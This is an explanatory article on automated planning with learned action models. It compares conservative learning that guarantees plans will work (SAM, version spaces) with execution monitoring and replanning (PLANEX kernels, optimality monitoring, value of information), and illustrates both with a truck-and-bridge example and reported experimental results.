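# Acting on learned planning models: guaranteeing plans in advance versus monitoring and replanning

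## What is a learned planning model, and how can a plan built on it fail?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that finds sequences of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. The program that searches for these sequences, called a planner, needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes. People usually write this description by hand, which is slow and error-prone, so researchers have looked for ways to learn it from recordings of past behaviour. Because a learned description may be wrong, researchers have taken two main approaches to using one. Some restrict the description so that every plan it yields is certain to work under stated assumptions, and accept that some solvable tasks will get no plan. Others let the agent act on a description that may be wrong, monitor what happens, and change the plan when something goes wrong.

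### States, actions and trajectories

In classical planning, the simplest and best-studied setting, a single agent acts in a world that it observes completely, and every action has exactly one outcome. The usual notation goes back to STRIPS, a planning system that Fikes and Nilsson published in 1971. A *state* assigns a value to each variable in a fixed list. *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models* (Stern and Juba, 2017) uses the example of a delivery world with one truck, one package and three locations. The variable TruckAt can be A, B or C, and PackageAt can be A, B, C or "on the truck".

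An action consists of *preconditions*, the values that must hold before it, and *effects*, the values that hold after it. Loading the package at A requires TruckAt = A and PackageAt = A, and its effect is that PackageAt becomes "on the truck". Variables that are not in the effects keep their values. An action is *applicable* in a state if its preconditions hold there. A *goal* specifies values for some of the variables, such as PackageAt = C. A *plan* is a sequence of actions, and it is a *sound plan* if each action is applicable in the real domain when its turn comes and the last state satisfies the goal. The preconditions and effects of all the actions together make up the *action model*. The planner uses only this model, so a plan that works in the model can still fail in the real domain.

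An algorithm learns an action model from a set of *trajectories*, each a recorded sequence of alternating states and actions from a past execution. A trajectory can be split into triplets of the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. If the package was at A before loading and on the truck afterwards, loading must have that effect. If the truck once drove from A to B with the package at C, having the package on board cannot be a precondition of driving. But a value that held every time someone performed an action may be either a precondition or a coincidence. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) point out in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* that the correct model is always among those that fit the trajectories, but other models fit them too, and plans from those may fail.

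Some learners are also trained on failed actions. *Learning STRIPS Operators from Noisy and Incomplete Observations* (2012) describes one whose data come from an agent that picks actions at random, including actions whose preconditions do not hold. Recordings of successful executions do not include such attempts.

### The truck and the bridge

To show what the missing evidence can mean, we construct a small example by adding a yes/no variable, Loaded, to the delivery world. Loaded repeats information already in PackageAt, but it lets a single value represent the condition "the truck is empty". The truck and the package are both at A, the truck is empty, and the package must get to C. A short bridge leads from A to C, and a long road leads from A through B to C.

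In the trajectories, the truck loads at A, unloads at C, and drives both stretches of the road, sometimes loaded and sometimes empty. It also crosses the bridge from A to C several times. The package is at A during some of these crossings and at B or C during others, but the truck is empty every time. This is because the bridge can't carry a loaded truck, a rule that nobody has told the agent.

Two models of the crossing fit these trajectories. In one, crossing requires only TruckAt = A, and in the other it also requires Loaded = no. With the first model, a planner that looks for the shortest plan will find one with three actions: load the package, cross the bridge and unload. With the second model it needs four, because the truck has to go through B. The second model happens to be right, but the trajectories could look the same if the bridge could hold any load and no driver had ever had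 a reason to take a package across.

### Four errors and what each does to plans

A learner can leave out a precondition or add one that does not belong, and it can do the same with effects.

A missing precondition makes plans fail. The first model of the bridge has this error, which led to the three-action plan. Every real plan still works in that model, including the long road, but the planner has no reason to choose the long road. Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025) measured a case of this in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*. They trained four learning algorithms on ten trajectories in each of 20 standard planning domains, then had a planner solve up to ten new problems per domain with each learned model. In the domain childsnack, one precondition involves a constant (a particular named object), and two of the learners, OffLAM and NOLAM, do not support constants. Their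 models lacked the precondition, and every plan built on them was inapplicable.

A superfluous precondition, on its own, can keep a planner from finding a plan but cannot make a plan fail, because any state that meets the extra conditions also meets the true ones. If the planner finds no plan for a solvable task, the result is a *refusal*. SAM, a learner that Juba and colleagues designed to avoid failing plans, produced no false plan in any of the 20 domains, but it solved none of the problems in two of them, nomystery and tpp. Stern and colleagues attribute its difficulties mainly to unnecessary negative preconditions (requirements that some fact be false). An extra condition is often harmless because it already holds wherever the agent would want to use the action. For this reason, *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) warns against judging a learned model by how closely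 its text matches the correct one.

A missing effect can make a plan fail, because the model still treats a fact as true after an action has made it false. This happened to OffLAM in the goldminer domain, where one action makes a certain fact false but no trajectory showed the change, and the error disrupted later steps of the plans. SAM and NOLAM learned from the same trajectories, but their models required the fact to be false before the action. The missing effect makes no difference in such states, so their plans worked. A missing effect can also keep the planner from finding a plan. If the model lacked the effect that unloading puts the package down at C, the planner would find no way to deliver it.

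False effects can also lead to plans that fail or rule out plans that would work. *Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) reports an example from ARMS, an earlier learning system. In a logistics domain, ARMS learned that loading a truck at a place turns that place into an airport. The planner then produced plans in which aeroplanes flew to the city centre, and the model solved none of the test problems. If a model instead included the false effect that driving to B loses the package, the planner would reject the long road unnecessarily.

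The measurements by Stern and colleagues show that the number of errors matters much less than what kind they are and where they occur. In the table, precision is the share of the learned preconditions that are in the correct model, and recall is the share of the correct preconditions that the learner found.

| Domain | Learner | Precision | Recall | Problems solved | False plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
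| childsnack | OffLAM | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0% | 100% |
| childsnack | SAM | 0.63 | 0.90 | 100% | 0% |
| goldminer | OffLAM | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0% | 100% |
| goldminer | SAM | 0.39 | 0.98 | 100% | 0% |
| nomystery | OffLAM | 0.94 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% |
| nomystery | SAM | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

A better test compares behaviour. For a set of test states, *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) compares the next states that the learned model allows with those that the true model allows. A planner may return invalid plans if the learned model allows transitions that do not exist, and may miss valid plans if it lacks transitions that do. This test can still mislead when the test states come from behaviour other than the planner's own. Stern and colleagues observe that if a model's mistakes make the goal look easier to reach, a planner can steer systematically towards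 the states that the model gets wrong. In the bridge example, the model without the load condition is wrong about only one stretch of all the loaded journeys the agent might plan, but the shortest plan crosses that stretch.

### Surprises with other causes

An agent may also meet an unexpected state because an outcome was random, or because something other than the agent changed the world. The sensible reaction depends on which of these happened.

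Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2011), in *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models*, use the example of a robot that picks up balls to explain the difference between a wrong model and a random outcome. The designer suspects that the gripper has a fault that would let it lift only light balls. If the fault exists, every attempt to lift a heavy ball fails, and if it does not, every attempt succeeds. Trying again helps only if the gripper instead slips at random. Suppose the chance of success on the first attempt is one half in both cases. After three independent attempts, the slipping gripper will have lifted the ball with probability 7/8. The probability is still 1/2 for the gripper with the suspected fault, and after the first failure the designer knows that further attempts are useless.

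An outside event is a change that the agent's actions did not cause, such as somebody else collecting the package while the truck is on its way. The action model may still be correct in this case, and rewriting it would then introduce an error. Juba and colleagues exclude random outcomes and outside events by assuming that actions have deterministic effects and that facts change only through actions. They consider these assumptions reasonable for video games, or for warehouses with reliable sensors. Any guarantee that depends on these assumptions does not apply where they are false.

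A model error can look like chance. Mordoch, Scala and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects*, give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction only in patients with a rare blood type. To an observer who does not record blood types, the drug seems to harm a few people at random. Recording them would let the observer infer from the same cases that the model is missing an effect. Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration*, tested a real robot arm with and without such context-dependent effects in its model. Without them, the arm solved 20% of the tasks with magnetic blocks, which stick together when stacked, and 40% of the plate-cleaning tasks. With a model that included them, learned from 250 trial actions in each domain, it solved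 every task in both domains.

### Trying an action whose preconditions do not hold

If the learned model lacks one of an action's preconditions, the agent may attempt the action when that precondition does not hold. The definitions of classical planning do not specify what happens then. Stern and colleagues, for example, leave the outcome of an inapplicable action undefined. Researchers have defined this outcome in different ways.

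Under the mildest convention, an action that fails changes nothing and the plan continues. Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do (2013) call this "generous execution semantics". They argue that it is practical because one should expect some actions to fail when the model is incomplete, and a planner can then add further actions as a safeguard. Under the stricter, standard convention, the whole plan fails if one action fails. They give an example of a plan with two actions, the first of which achieves the goal if it can run. It is uncertain whether the first action has a precondition that is false at the start, whether the second achieves the goal, and whether the second has a certain side effect, which gives eight possible models. The plan succeeds in six of them under the generous convention, because the second action can still achieve the goal when the first fails, and in four under the strict one.

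Neither convention covers an attempt that changes the world in a way the agent did not predict. Jewett and colleagues describe a robot that wipes a stained plate. If the sponge is already dirty, wiping makes the plate dirtier, and if a can is standing on the plate, wiping knocks it off. In both cases, the robot's next plan has to start from a changed state that it may never have seen.

In one version of the bridge example, a barrier stops the loaded truck at the entrance, leaving it at A with the package on board and the long road still open. In the other, there is no barrier, and the bridge collapses with the truck on it. The agent is then in a *dead end*, a state from which it can no longer reach the goal. The crossing was also an *irreversible action*, one after which the agent cannot return to its previous state. In a deterministic world, any action that takes the agent from a solvable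 state into a dead end is irreversible, because if the agent could return, it could still reach the goal. But an irreversible action doesn't always lead to a dead end. If the bridge had collapsed just behind the truck, the crossing would have been irreversible, but the package would still have arrived.

No loaded truck ever went onto the bridge, so the trajectories are identical in both versions, and the agent cannot tell from them which version it faces.

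### The two approaches

The first approach is to rule out failure before acting. Stern and Juba consider settings where a failed execution would have severe consequences, or where the agent lacks the computing power to replan, such as a team of tiny robots delivering a drug inside a human body. Such an agent may not try an action just to see what happens, so past trajectories are its only source of information. It therefore plans with a *safe action model*, a learned model that permits an action only where it is truly applicable and predicts exactly the state that results. For the truck, this means keeping the condition Loaded = no on the bridge because nothing in the trajectories contradicts it. The truck takes the long road and delivers the package in both versions. It would do so even if the bridge could carry any load, and if the trajectories contained no driving on the long road, the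 planner would find no plan.

The second approach accepts that plans may fail. Stern and Juba write that in most earlier work, an agent that fails to execute a planned action plans again and may refine its model, so it learns from failures as well as successes. Such an agent may start from an *optimistic model*, which assumes that an action is applicable unless the evidence rules it out. The agent compares what it observes with what it expected (*execution monitoring*), and after a mismatch it either computes a new plan from the current state (*replanning*) or changes the old one (*plan repair*). In version one, the truck drives up to the barrier, and the agent notices that it is still at A, adds the load condition to its model and goes round by B. It has lost one attempt, but if the bridge had been strong enough, it would have found a shortcut that the cautious agent never tries. In version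 two, the agent may notice the collapse just as quickly, but no new plan can then deliver the package.

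## How can a plan be guaranteed to work before any action is taken?

Stern and Juba proved that an agent needs only recordings of successful executions to guarantee that its plans will work, if its learner treats every value as a precondition of an action until a recording shows that the action works without it.

### The learning rule

The learner first gathers all the triplets in which a given action occurs. A value can be a real precondition only if it held in every recorded state before the action. The real preconditions therefore lie somewhere between no conditions at all and the full set of values that those states share. The conservative model takes the full set:

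*learned preconditions = all values that held in every recorded state before the action*

For effects, the trajectories set limits on both sides. A value that was absent before the action and present after it must be an effect, and a value that was absent after the action even once cannot be one. That leaves the values that held both before and after the action every time, which the action may set or may leave alone. The conservative model includes only changes that some trajectory shows:

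*learned effects = all values that were absent before the action and present after it in at least one triplet*

Juba and colleagues describe the same rule as a process of elimination. The learner starts with every possible value as a precondition and with no effects. For each triplet, it permanently deletes the preconditions that did not hold and adds the changes that occurred as effects. An action that appears in no trajectory stays out of the model, so an agent without trajectories cannot plan anything.

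Suppose the truck's trajectories contain three crossings of the bridge:

| Crossing | TruckAt before | TruckAt after | PackageAt before and after | Loaded before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A | no |
| 2 | A | C | B | no |
| 3 | A | C | C | no |

A model learned from crossing 1 alone allows the truck to cross only while the package is at A. Adding crossing 2 removes that condition, and adding crossing 3 changes nothing. The learned preconditions are TruckAt = A and Loaded = no, and the only learned effect is TruckAt = C.

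The truck has driven both stretches of the long road loaded as well as empty, so the only precondition for driving a stretch is that the truck is at its start. The planner therefore returns the four-action plan through B. If every recorded trip on the long road had been empty, Loaded = no would have remained a precondition there too, and the planner would have returned no plan.

### Why plans from this model cannot fail

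The conservative model permits an action only in states where it is truly applicable. Every recorded action succeeded, so all of the action's real preconditions held each time and are among the learned ones. Any state that satisfies the learned preconditions therefore also satisfies the real ones.

The model also predicts exactly the state that results, which completes the proof that it is safe. The argument considers each variable separately. If the action has no effect on a variable, no trajectory shows a change, so the model contains no effect on it and predicts its value correctly. If the action sets the variable to some value and at least one trajectory shows the change, the model contains that effect and again predicts the value correctly.

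The difficult case is an effect that no trajectory reveals. Suppose crossing the bridge always shuts the truck's rear door, but every driver had already shut it before crossing. The model then lacks this effect, but the learning rule has made "door shut" a precondition because the door was shut before every recorded crossing. The model therefore permits the crossing only when the door is already shut, so the missing effect makes no difference. The same is true of any hidden effect, because if an action always leaves a variable at some value and no trajectory shows it changing, the variable must have had that value beforehand every time. SAM's plans in the goldminer domain worked for this reason.

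The guarantee for single actions carries over to whole plans. The agent starts in the state the planner assumed, so the first action is applicable and leads to the predicted state. The next action is then applicable for the same reason, and so on until the agent reaches the goal.

No learner can keep this guarantee and refuse fewer tasks from the same trajectories alone. Juba and colleagues prove that the conservative model permits every transition that any other provably safe model permits. Each precondition it retains held in every recorded state where the action was taken, so the data cannot rule out that the action requires it. Loaded = no on the bridge is an example. To refuse less often, the agent needs more data or knowledge from another source, such as an engineer's load rating. Its own plans do not supply that data, because they use each action only in states that already satisfy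 the learned preconditions.

### How many trajectories are enough?

Refusals become rarer as varied trajectories remove superfluous preconditions. Stern and Juba calculate how many trajectories are enough to make them rare. They assume an unknown probability distribution over solvable tasks, each paired with a trajectory that solves it. A human expert or another planner may have produced the solutions, and the distribution may have any shape. The training trajectories are independent draws from it, and the new task comes from the same distribution. It is then sufficient to have

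m ≥ (2 ln d) · (|A| / ε) · (|X| + log₂(2|A| / δ))

trajectories, where

- m is the number of trajectories;
- d is the largest number of values that any variable can take;
- |A| is the number of actions, counting a drive from A to B and a drive from B to C as two;
- |X| is the number of variables that describe a state;
- ε is the highest acceptable probability that the agent refuses a new solvable task;
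- δ is the highest acceptable probability that the training sample is so unrepresentative that the refusal rate exceeds ε.

For a domain with 30 actions (|A| = 30) and 20 yes/no variables (|X| = 20, d = 2), setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 2 ln 2 × (30/0.1) × (20 + log₂ 1,200) ≈ 1.386 × 300 × 30.23, or about 12,600 trajectories. Halving ε doubles this number. Dividing δ by ten instead adds only about 1,400, because δ appears inside the logarithm.

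The proof allows half of ε for tasks that need an action rarely seen in the trajectories, and half for tasks that need a familiar action in a state that the learned preconditions exclude. To limit these exclusions, Stern and Juba consider every set of preconditions that the learner could produce. If a set would block the recorded solutions of more than a fraction ε/2 of the tasks, each new trajectory has at least an ε/2 chance of using an action where the set forbids it, which would rule the set out. The set therefore remains after m trajectories with probability at most (1 − ε/2)^m. For large enough m, the sum of these probabilities over all such sets stays below δ/2. The published count of the sets leaves out the possibility that an action has no condition on some variable. Including it raises the requirement in the example to about 13,300, so 12,600 is best read as approximate.

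Neither ε nor δ is the probability that a plan fails. With only two trajectories, or a very unrepresentative sample, the agent may refuse almost every task, but the plans it does find still work. If the new tasks differ from the training tasks, the limit on refusals no longer applies, but the plans are still sound.

A refusal can also mean that the task has no solution. Stern and Juba show that if a share μ of all tasks is solvable and the agent refuses a share ε of those, the probability that a refused task is solvable is εμ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ). With ε = 0.1, this is about 9% when half of all tasks are solvable and about 47% when nine tenths are. When most tasks are solvable, a refusal is therefore weak evidence that a task has no solution, even if the agent rarely refuses solvable ones.

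The bound is a worst-case figure that holds for every distribution of tasks and treats every action as unrelated to the others. The later version of SAM by Juba and colleagues learns a *lifted* model, in which one description with parameters, such as "drive a truck from one place to another", covers all trucks and places. The agent can then use a trip from A to B to learn about trips from B to C, and the number of trajectories needed no longer grows with the number of objects. For a small delivery domain with three lifted actions and ε = δ = 0.05, their bound is 324 trajectories.

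In their experiments on twelve standard planning domains, the learner needed far fewer. They fed in triplets until the learned model matched the real one. A single trajectory was enough in eleven domains, and parking took two. But these results do not carry over to every domain, since SAM failed in nomystery and tpp after ten trajectories.

Lifting also assumes that an action follows the same rule wherever the agent performs it. If the model treated crossing the bridge and driving on the road as two instances of one driving action, a single loaded trip on the road would also remove the condition Loaded = no from the bridge. The planner would then send the loaded truck across the bridge. The guarantee holds only if crossing the bridge is a separate action, or if the model describes places in a way that distinguishes the bridge from the road.

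### Fitting the data and being safe

Many learning algorithms aim for a *consistent* model, one that reproduces every recorded transition. Safety is a much stronger requirement, because a safe model must also be right about states that no trajectory contains. Juba and colleagues show that a consistent model can be unsafe by describing one in which all effects are correct but no action has any preconditions. This model is consistent with every trajectory of successful actions because it allows every action in every state, including actions that are impossible there. In the delivery world, it would allow the truck to unload a package that it does not carry, or to cross the bridge from A while standing at B.

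*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) presents a robot-planning system that learns an action model from triplets of a camera image, an action and the next image. The learner invents its own yes/no facts to describe the scenes, then searches for preconditions and effects that explain the transitions. Empty preconditions would fit every transition, so the learner also uses evidence from actions missing from the data. If the data show some actions in a state but never a certain other action, the learner treats that action as impossible there by default. It can make exceptions, with a penalty, since an action may be missing simply because nobody tried it. Among models that fit equally well, it prefers fewer effects and then fewer preconditions, whereas SAM keeps every precondition that the data allow.

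In the bridge example, this presumption would give the right answer. The trajectories show a loaded truck at A driving to B but never crossing, so the learner would look for a precondition that excludes the crossing. But the presumption is a rule of thumb and carries no guarantee, as one of their experiments illustrates. In a simulated table-setting domain with five objects and seven placements, they trained a model on 12,000 transitions, and it reproduced all of them exactly. But when they tested the system on 200 pairs of start and goal images for each task length, its success rate fell as the tasks became longer, plausibly because a longer plan offers more chances to use an action that the model wrongly permits.

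Two other details in the same work limit what this result shows. The system solved every test task at every length in a block-stacking domain and in a table-setting domain with real images. Ajith and Chamzas also checked plans against a reference graph that covers only part of the table-setting domain, so a plan could count as a failure if it used a possible transition that the graph didn't list. The experiment still shows that the two properties are distinct, because the model agreed with all the recorded transitions but some of its plans failed the test.

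### The two ends of the set of consistent models

The conservative model and the model without preconditions both fit the successful trajectories, as do many models between them. Aineto and Scala (2024), in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees*, study this whole set. They use an older idea from machine learning, the *version space*, which is the set of all hypotheses that agree with the examples so far. A learner can represent this set by storing only its most restrictive and most permissive hypotheses, because everything between them also agrees with the examples.

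Aineto and Scala's *sound* model, at the restrictive end, contains only the transitions that every consistent model permits. They reach the same model as Stern and Juba by a different route, and their proof confirms that no safe model can permit more. Their *complete* model, at the permissive end, contains every transition that at least one consistent model permits. This optimistic model includes every plan that works in the real domain. Many of its other plans will fail, but if it yields no plan for a task, the task is certainly unsolvable.

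The complete model usually cannot be written as an ordinary action model. Suppose the agent has seen the three crossings in the table, and an attempt to enter the bridge has also failed when the truck was loaded and at B. The unmet precondition may have been TruckAt = A or Loaded = no. To allow for both possibilities, the complete model must permit the crossing if either condition holds, but an ordinary list of preconditions cannot contain an "or".

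Effects raise a similar difficulty. In all three crossings the truck was empty before and after, so in one consistent model crossing sets Loaded to "no", and in another it leaves Loaded unchanged. These models predict different states only when the truck starts out loaded. The complete model must include both outcomes, so the action is nondeterministic in the model even though the real action has a single outcome.

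A successful action can remove preconditions from the sound model, but only a failed action can add preconditions to the complete one. An agent that learns only from successes therefore never rules out the model without preconditions. When enough examples of both kinds make the sound and complete models identical, only one model remains in the set, and it is the true one if the assumptions hold.

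Aineto and Scala compared the sound and complete models in four standard domains, which they made harder by adding irrelevant parameters to the actions. They scored how well each model classified unseen transitions as possible or impossible, using a measure that penalizes both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The complete model generally did better after few examples, and the sound model overtook it later. Because the scores measure only classification, they do not show how many planning tasks an agent would solve with either model. They do suggest that the sound model rejects many possible transitions early in learning.

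### What the guarantee assumes

The proof that plans cannot fail assumes that the real action model can be expressed in the learner's language, that actions have deterministic effects, that the trajectories record every state completely and correctly, and that the domain does not change. If any of these assumptions is false, the learner can produce an unsafe model with no sign that anything is wrong.

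In the bridge example, the plan's safety depends on which preconditions the language can express. Without the extra variable Loaded, a precondition in Stern and Juba's notation could not express "the truck is empty". TruckAt = A would then be the only precondition left after the crossings in the table, and the planner would take the loaded truck onto the bridge. Juba and colleagues describe states with yes/no facts and allow negative preconditions, so "the package is not on the truck" can remain as a precondition without an extra variable.

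Aineto and Scala point out that if no consistent model remains, either the data contain errors or the language is unsuitable. But successful actions never rule out an empty list of preconditions, so they cannot reveal a missing condition in this way. Without the variable Loaded, the agent would notice the problem only after a loaded crossing failed.

Richer languages are possible, but some need much more data. Mordoch and colleagues extended SAM to conditional effects, which occur only if another condition holds. If the records don't show which of several conditions triggers an effect, their model permits the action only when the outcome would be the same whichever one does. Suppose an allergic reaction to the flu medicine might depend on either blood type or age. The model then allows the medicine for patients with both risk factors, for whom it predicts the reaction, for patients with neither,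 and for patients who already have the reaction.

Their method assumes that each effect of an action has only one triggering condition, and that the largest number of facts in such a condition, n, is known in advance. They also prove that, in the worst case, the number of trajectories needed by any learner with a safety guarantee grows exponentially with n. Any combination of facts that no trajectory contains could trigger a harmful effect, so a safe model must forbid the action whenever such a combination holds. The lower bound contains the factor (|F|/3n)^n, where |F| is the number of facts in the domain. With 60 facts, this factor is 20 for n = 1, 100 for n = 2 and about 300 for n = 3. In most of the six domains they tested, however, a few trajectories were enough to learn a model equivalent to the real one.

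*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* presents two algorithms for quantities such as fuel or money. The basic one, N-SAM, permits an action only after the agent has seen it in at least n + 1 sufficiently different states, where n is the number of numeric variables. The improved version, N-SAM*, permits an action in at least some states after a single observation and keeps the guarantee. Both guarantees assume calculations without rounding errors. The paper also lists other SAM-family algorithms for random effects and incompletely observed states.

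Errors in the recordings are especially harmful because the learner never restores a deleted precondition. If a faulty sensor reports "loaded" during one empty crossing, the condition Loaded = no is permanently removed. Chance can also remove it. If the bridge holds a loaded truck nine times out of ten, a single successful crossing with a load deletes the condition. Juba and colleagues believe that the method could tolerate independent random errors if all facts have the same error rate, even an unknown one, or if the rate for each fact is known, though the model would then be safe only with high probability. If the world itself is random and the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, they argue that learning a safe model appears to be impossible, because the learner could not tell a real precondition with a noisy sensor from a fact that merely tends to accompany the action.

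The last assumption is that the domain has not changed since the trajectories were recorded. If the road has since flooded, the plan through B will fail even though the learner made no mistake. This is a reason to monitor even a guaranteed plan during execution.

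## How does an agent notice during execution that something has gone wrong?

During execution, an agent can check whether the facts about the world match what its plan requires. Checking every fact is usually impractical, so the agent has to know which ones matter at each point. In the early 1970s, the Stanford Research Institute used a program called PLANEX to carry out plans on a mobile robot. PLANEX identified the relevant facts from the way the actions in a plan depend on one another.

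### Triangle tables

PLANEX received its plans from the planner STRIPS. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) describes how the system arranged each plan in a *triangle table*. Each row lists the facts that one action needs, and the last row lists what the goal needs. The columns show whether each fact comes from the initial state or an earlier action.

The table below shows this for the three-action plan that takes the loaded truck across the bridge. The model used to make the plan lacks the load condition, so its only precondition for crossing is TruckAt = A.

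| | True at the start | From loading | From crossing | From unloading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading at A needs | TruckAt = A, PackageAt = A | | | |
| Crossing to C needs | TruckAt = A | | | |
| Unloading at C needs | | PackageAt = on the truck | TruckAt = C | |
| The goal needs | | | | PackageAt = C |

The facts that must hold before a given action are those in its row and every row below, counting only the columns for the initial state and earlier actions. This leaves out facts that the remaining actions will supply. Fikes and colleagues call this set of facts a *kernel*. Before the crossing, the kernel contains TruckAt = A and PackageAt = "on the truck". The crossing doesn't need the package on board, but unloading does, and no remaining action would put it there.

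| Remaining plan | Kernel |
|---|---|
| load, cross, unload | TruckAt = A, PackageAt = A |
| cross, unload | TruckAt = A, PackageAt = on the truck |
| unload | TruckAt = C, PackageAt = on the truck |
| nothing | PackageAt = C |

Before every step, PLANEX looks for a true kernel, starting with the one closest to the goal, and performs the first action of the corresponding remaining plan. If somebody has already loaded the truck, the kernel for "cross, unload" is true and PLANEX skips the loading. If the package slips off during loading and stays at A, the kernel for the whole plan is still true, so PLANEX loads again. If another driver has taken the package to B, no kernel is true and PLANEX calls STRIPS to make a new plan.

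Fikes and colleagues noted that many of these problems would disappear if the robot made a whole new plan after each step, but they rejected this as too slow. In one of their tests, STRIPS took more than 12 minutes to find a plan of seven actions. Checking kernels also took time, because PLANEX had to prove each fact from its description of the world. The table reduced this work, since a single false fact rules out every kernel that contains it. If the package is not on the truck, for example, PLANEX can rule out two of the four kernels at once.

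*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) traces how PLANEX would handle a task in which the robot must push three boxes together but has incorrect information about the rooms. On its way to the first box, the robot bumps into a box it did not know about, and PLANEX repeats the action along a different route. PLANEX then skips a push because the first box is already next to the second. Later the robot reaches a door it believed was open and finds it closed. No kernel is true any more, so STRIPS finds a way through another room.

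A kernel identifies the facts that matter, but the agent has to observe them. The robot did not learn that the door was closed until it arrived, though the kernel had included the condition that the door be open from the beginning. All the errors in this example concern the state of the rooms. Fikes assumes that the action descriptions are correct, and his guarantee that a true kernel leads to the goal depends on that assumption.

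### Checking less than a kernel, or more

The least demanding form of monitoring is to check only the preconditions of the next action. It requires few observations but finds problems at the last moment. Suppose the truck takes the long road from A through B to C, and the stretch after B has flooded. An agent that checks only the next action discovers the flood at B, when it may be too late for a good detour.

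An agent that checks the whole kernel can discover the flood while still at A, if it can observe a distant road. It must then keep observing that road until the truck gets there. Early detection can also mislead. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2013) gives the example of a traffic jam on a route that the driver will not reach for several hours. The jam may clear before then, in which case changing plans immediately would lead to an unnecessary detour.

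An agent can detect every deviation right after it occurs by comparing the complete predicted state with the complete observed state. To do this, it must observe every variable after every action, and many of the differences it finds will not affect the plan. For example, if crossing the bridge shuts the truck's rear door and the model lacks this effect, the agent will detect a difference even when nothing later in the plan depends on the door. The agent can use such differences to correct its model, but if it replans after every one, it will often do so unnecessarily.

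A plan may also stop being the best one even though it still works. If a new road opens between A and C, every precondition of the old plan still holds, so checking the kernel gives the agent no reason to reconsider. Fritz and McIlraith (2007) developed an algorithm for this problem in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*. They were partly motivated by robot football, where a team observes the field about ten times a second and cannot replan each time.

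One planner searches for the lowest-cost plan and records the alternatives it considers. For each step of the chosen plan, it stores formulas that use the current state to calculate the cost of the remaining plan and a lower bound on the cost of each alternative. When the observed state differs from the predicted one, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. If the remaining plan still works and no feasible alternative has a lower bound below that plan's cost, the plan is certain to be optimal under the model. Otherwise the agent replans.

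Fritz and McIlraith illustrate this with a buyer who can choose between two markets. The nearer market charges more per item, but for a small order the shorter drive makes up for it. If the order grows, the cheaper market may become the better choice, and the monitor detects this by recalculating the two costs. The monitor can ignore a price change at a market the planner never considered, because that price appears in none of the formulas.

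They tested the algorithm on nine problems of this kind by changing one fact at a time, which gave 2,574 cases. The algorithm confirmed that the plan was still optimal in 1,785 cases, and in 105 the plan no longer worked. In the remaining 684, it could not confirm optimality and triggered replanning, but about half of these replans were unnecessary, since a new search found that the old plan was still the best in 340 cases. The algorithm was 209 times as fast as replanning on average, and it was slower in only eight cases.

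Monitoring for optimality requires more observations than monitoring a kernel, because the agent also needs the facts that determine the cost of its alternatives. The buyer, for example, has to know the prices at both markets, including the one the plan doesn't visit. Monitoring for optimality can still require fewer observations than comparing full states, because the formulas show which facts are irrelevant.

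### When is a check worth its cost?

Boutilier treats each check as a purchase of information. It is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does, and if the expected improvement exceeds the cost. To calculate this, the agent needs four kinds of input:

- the probability that each precondition will fail before the plan needs it;
- the value of the outcome if the agent tries an action whose precondition has failed;
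- the value of the best alternative plan at each point;
- the probability that a sensor reports a failure that has not happened, or misses one that has.

Suppose the truck is at B and the chance that the road to C has flooded is 10%. A delivery over the open road is worth 20. If the truck knows about the flood, it can take a detour worth 8, but if it first drives into the water and has to turn back, the outcome is worth only 2. With a perfect sensor,

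*value of checking = probability of a flood × (value with warning − value without warning) = 0.1 × (8 − 2) = 0.6*

The agent should therefore pay 0.5 for the check, but not 0.7.

Sensor errors can make the same check worthless. If the sensor misses 30% of floods and reports a flood on 10% of dry days, the probability of a flood after a flood report is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.09), or about 44%. Driving on is then worth 0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 2, or about 12, which is still better than the detour. The truck should drive on regardless of the report, so a single reading has no value.

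The value of checking the road from A depends on whether the agent will check again at B, and on how much better the alternatives at A are. Boutilier therefore formulates the whole problem as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of sequential decisions by an agent that cannot see the true state directly. With n preconditions, the process has 2ⁿ states, and the agent chooses among up to 2ⁿ combinations of checks at each step.

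His approximation solves a separate small problem for each precondition, as if no other could fail, and combines the answers during execution. In the simplest version, the agent gives up the plan only if a single precondition is doubtful enough to justify doing so. This can be too optimistic, since ten independent preconditions that each hold with probability 0.95 have only about a 60% chance of all holding. To account for later failures, a second version works backwards from the end of the plan and lowers the value of continuing.

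Boutilier first presented this work in 2000, and his computing times reflect the hardware of that period. For a plan of three steps, an exact algorithm took 9,608 seconds and the approximation took 5.78 seconds. On another three-step plan, he stopped the exact algorithm after more than 21 hours, while the approximation finished in about 5 seconds. He also computed an approximate solution to a 400-step problem in about four hours.

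He could measure the loss only on the three-step plan that the exact algorithm had solved. Over 1,331 combinations of initial probabilities, both versions came within 5% of the optimal value on average. The largest loss was about 17% for the simple version and 14% for the adjusted one. All the decisions were optimal when every precondition had at least a 90% chance of holding, which is when an agent would normally choose the plan. Nobody knows how close the 400-step solution came to the optimum. The method also assumes that preconditions fail independently, which would be wrong if a storm flooded several roads at once.

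### The loop in recent systems

Recent systems still use the basic loop of planning, acting, observing and replanning. In *Intelligent Execution through Plan Analysis* (2024), Borrajo and Veloso use the dependencies within a plan to decide what a robot should sense. Their program lists every fact that one action supplies to a later action or to the goal. After each action, the robot senses these facts and the action's effects.

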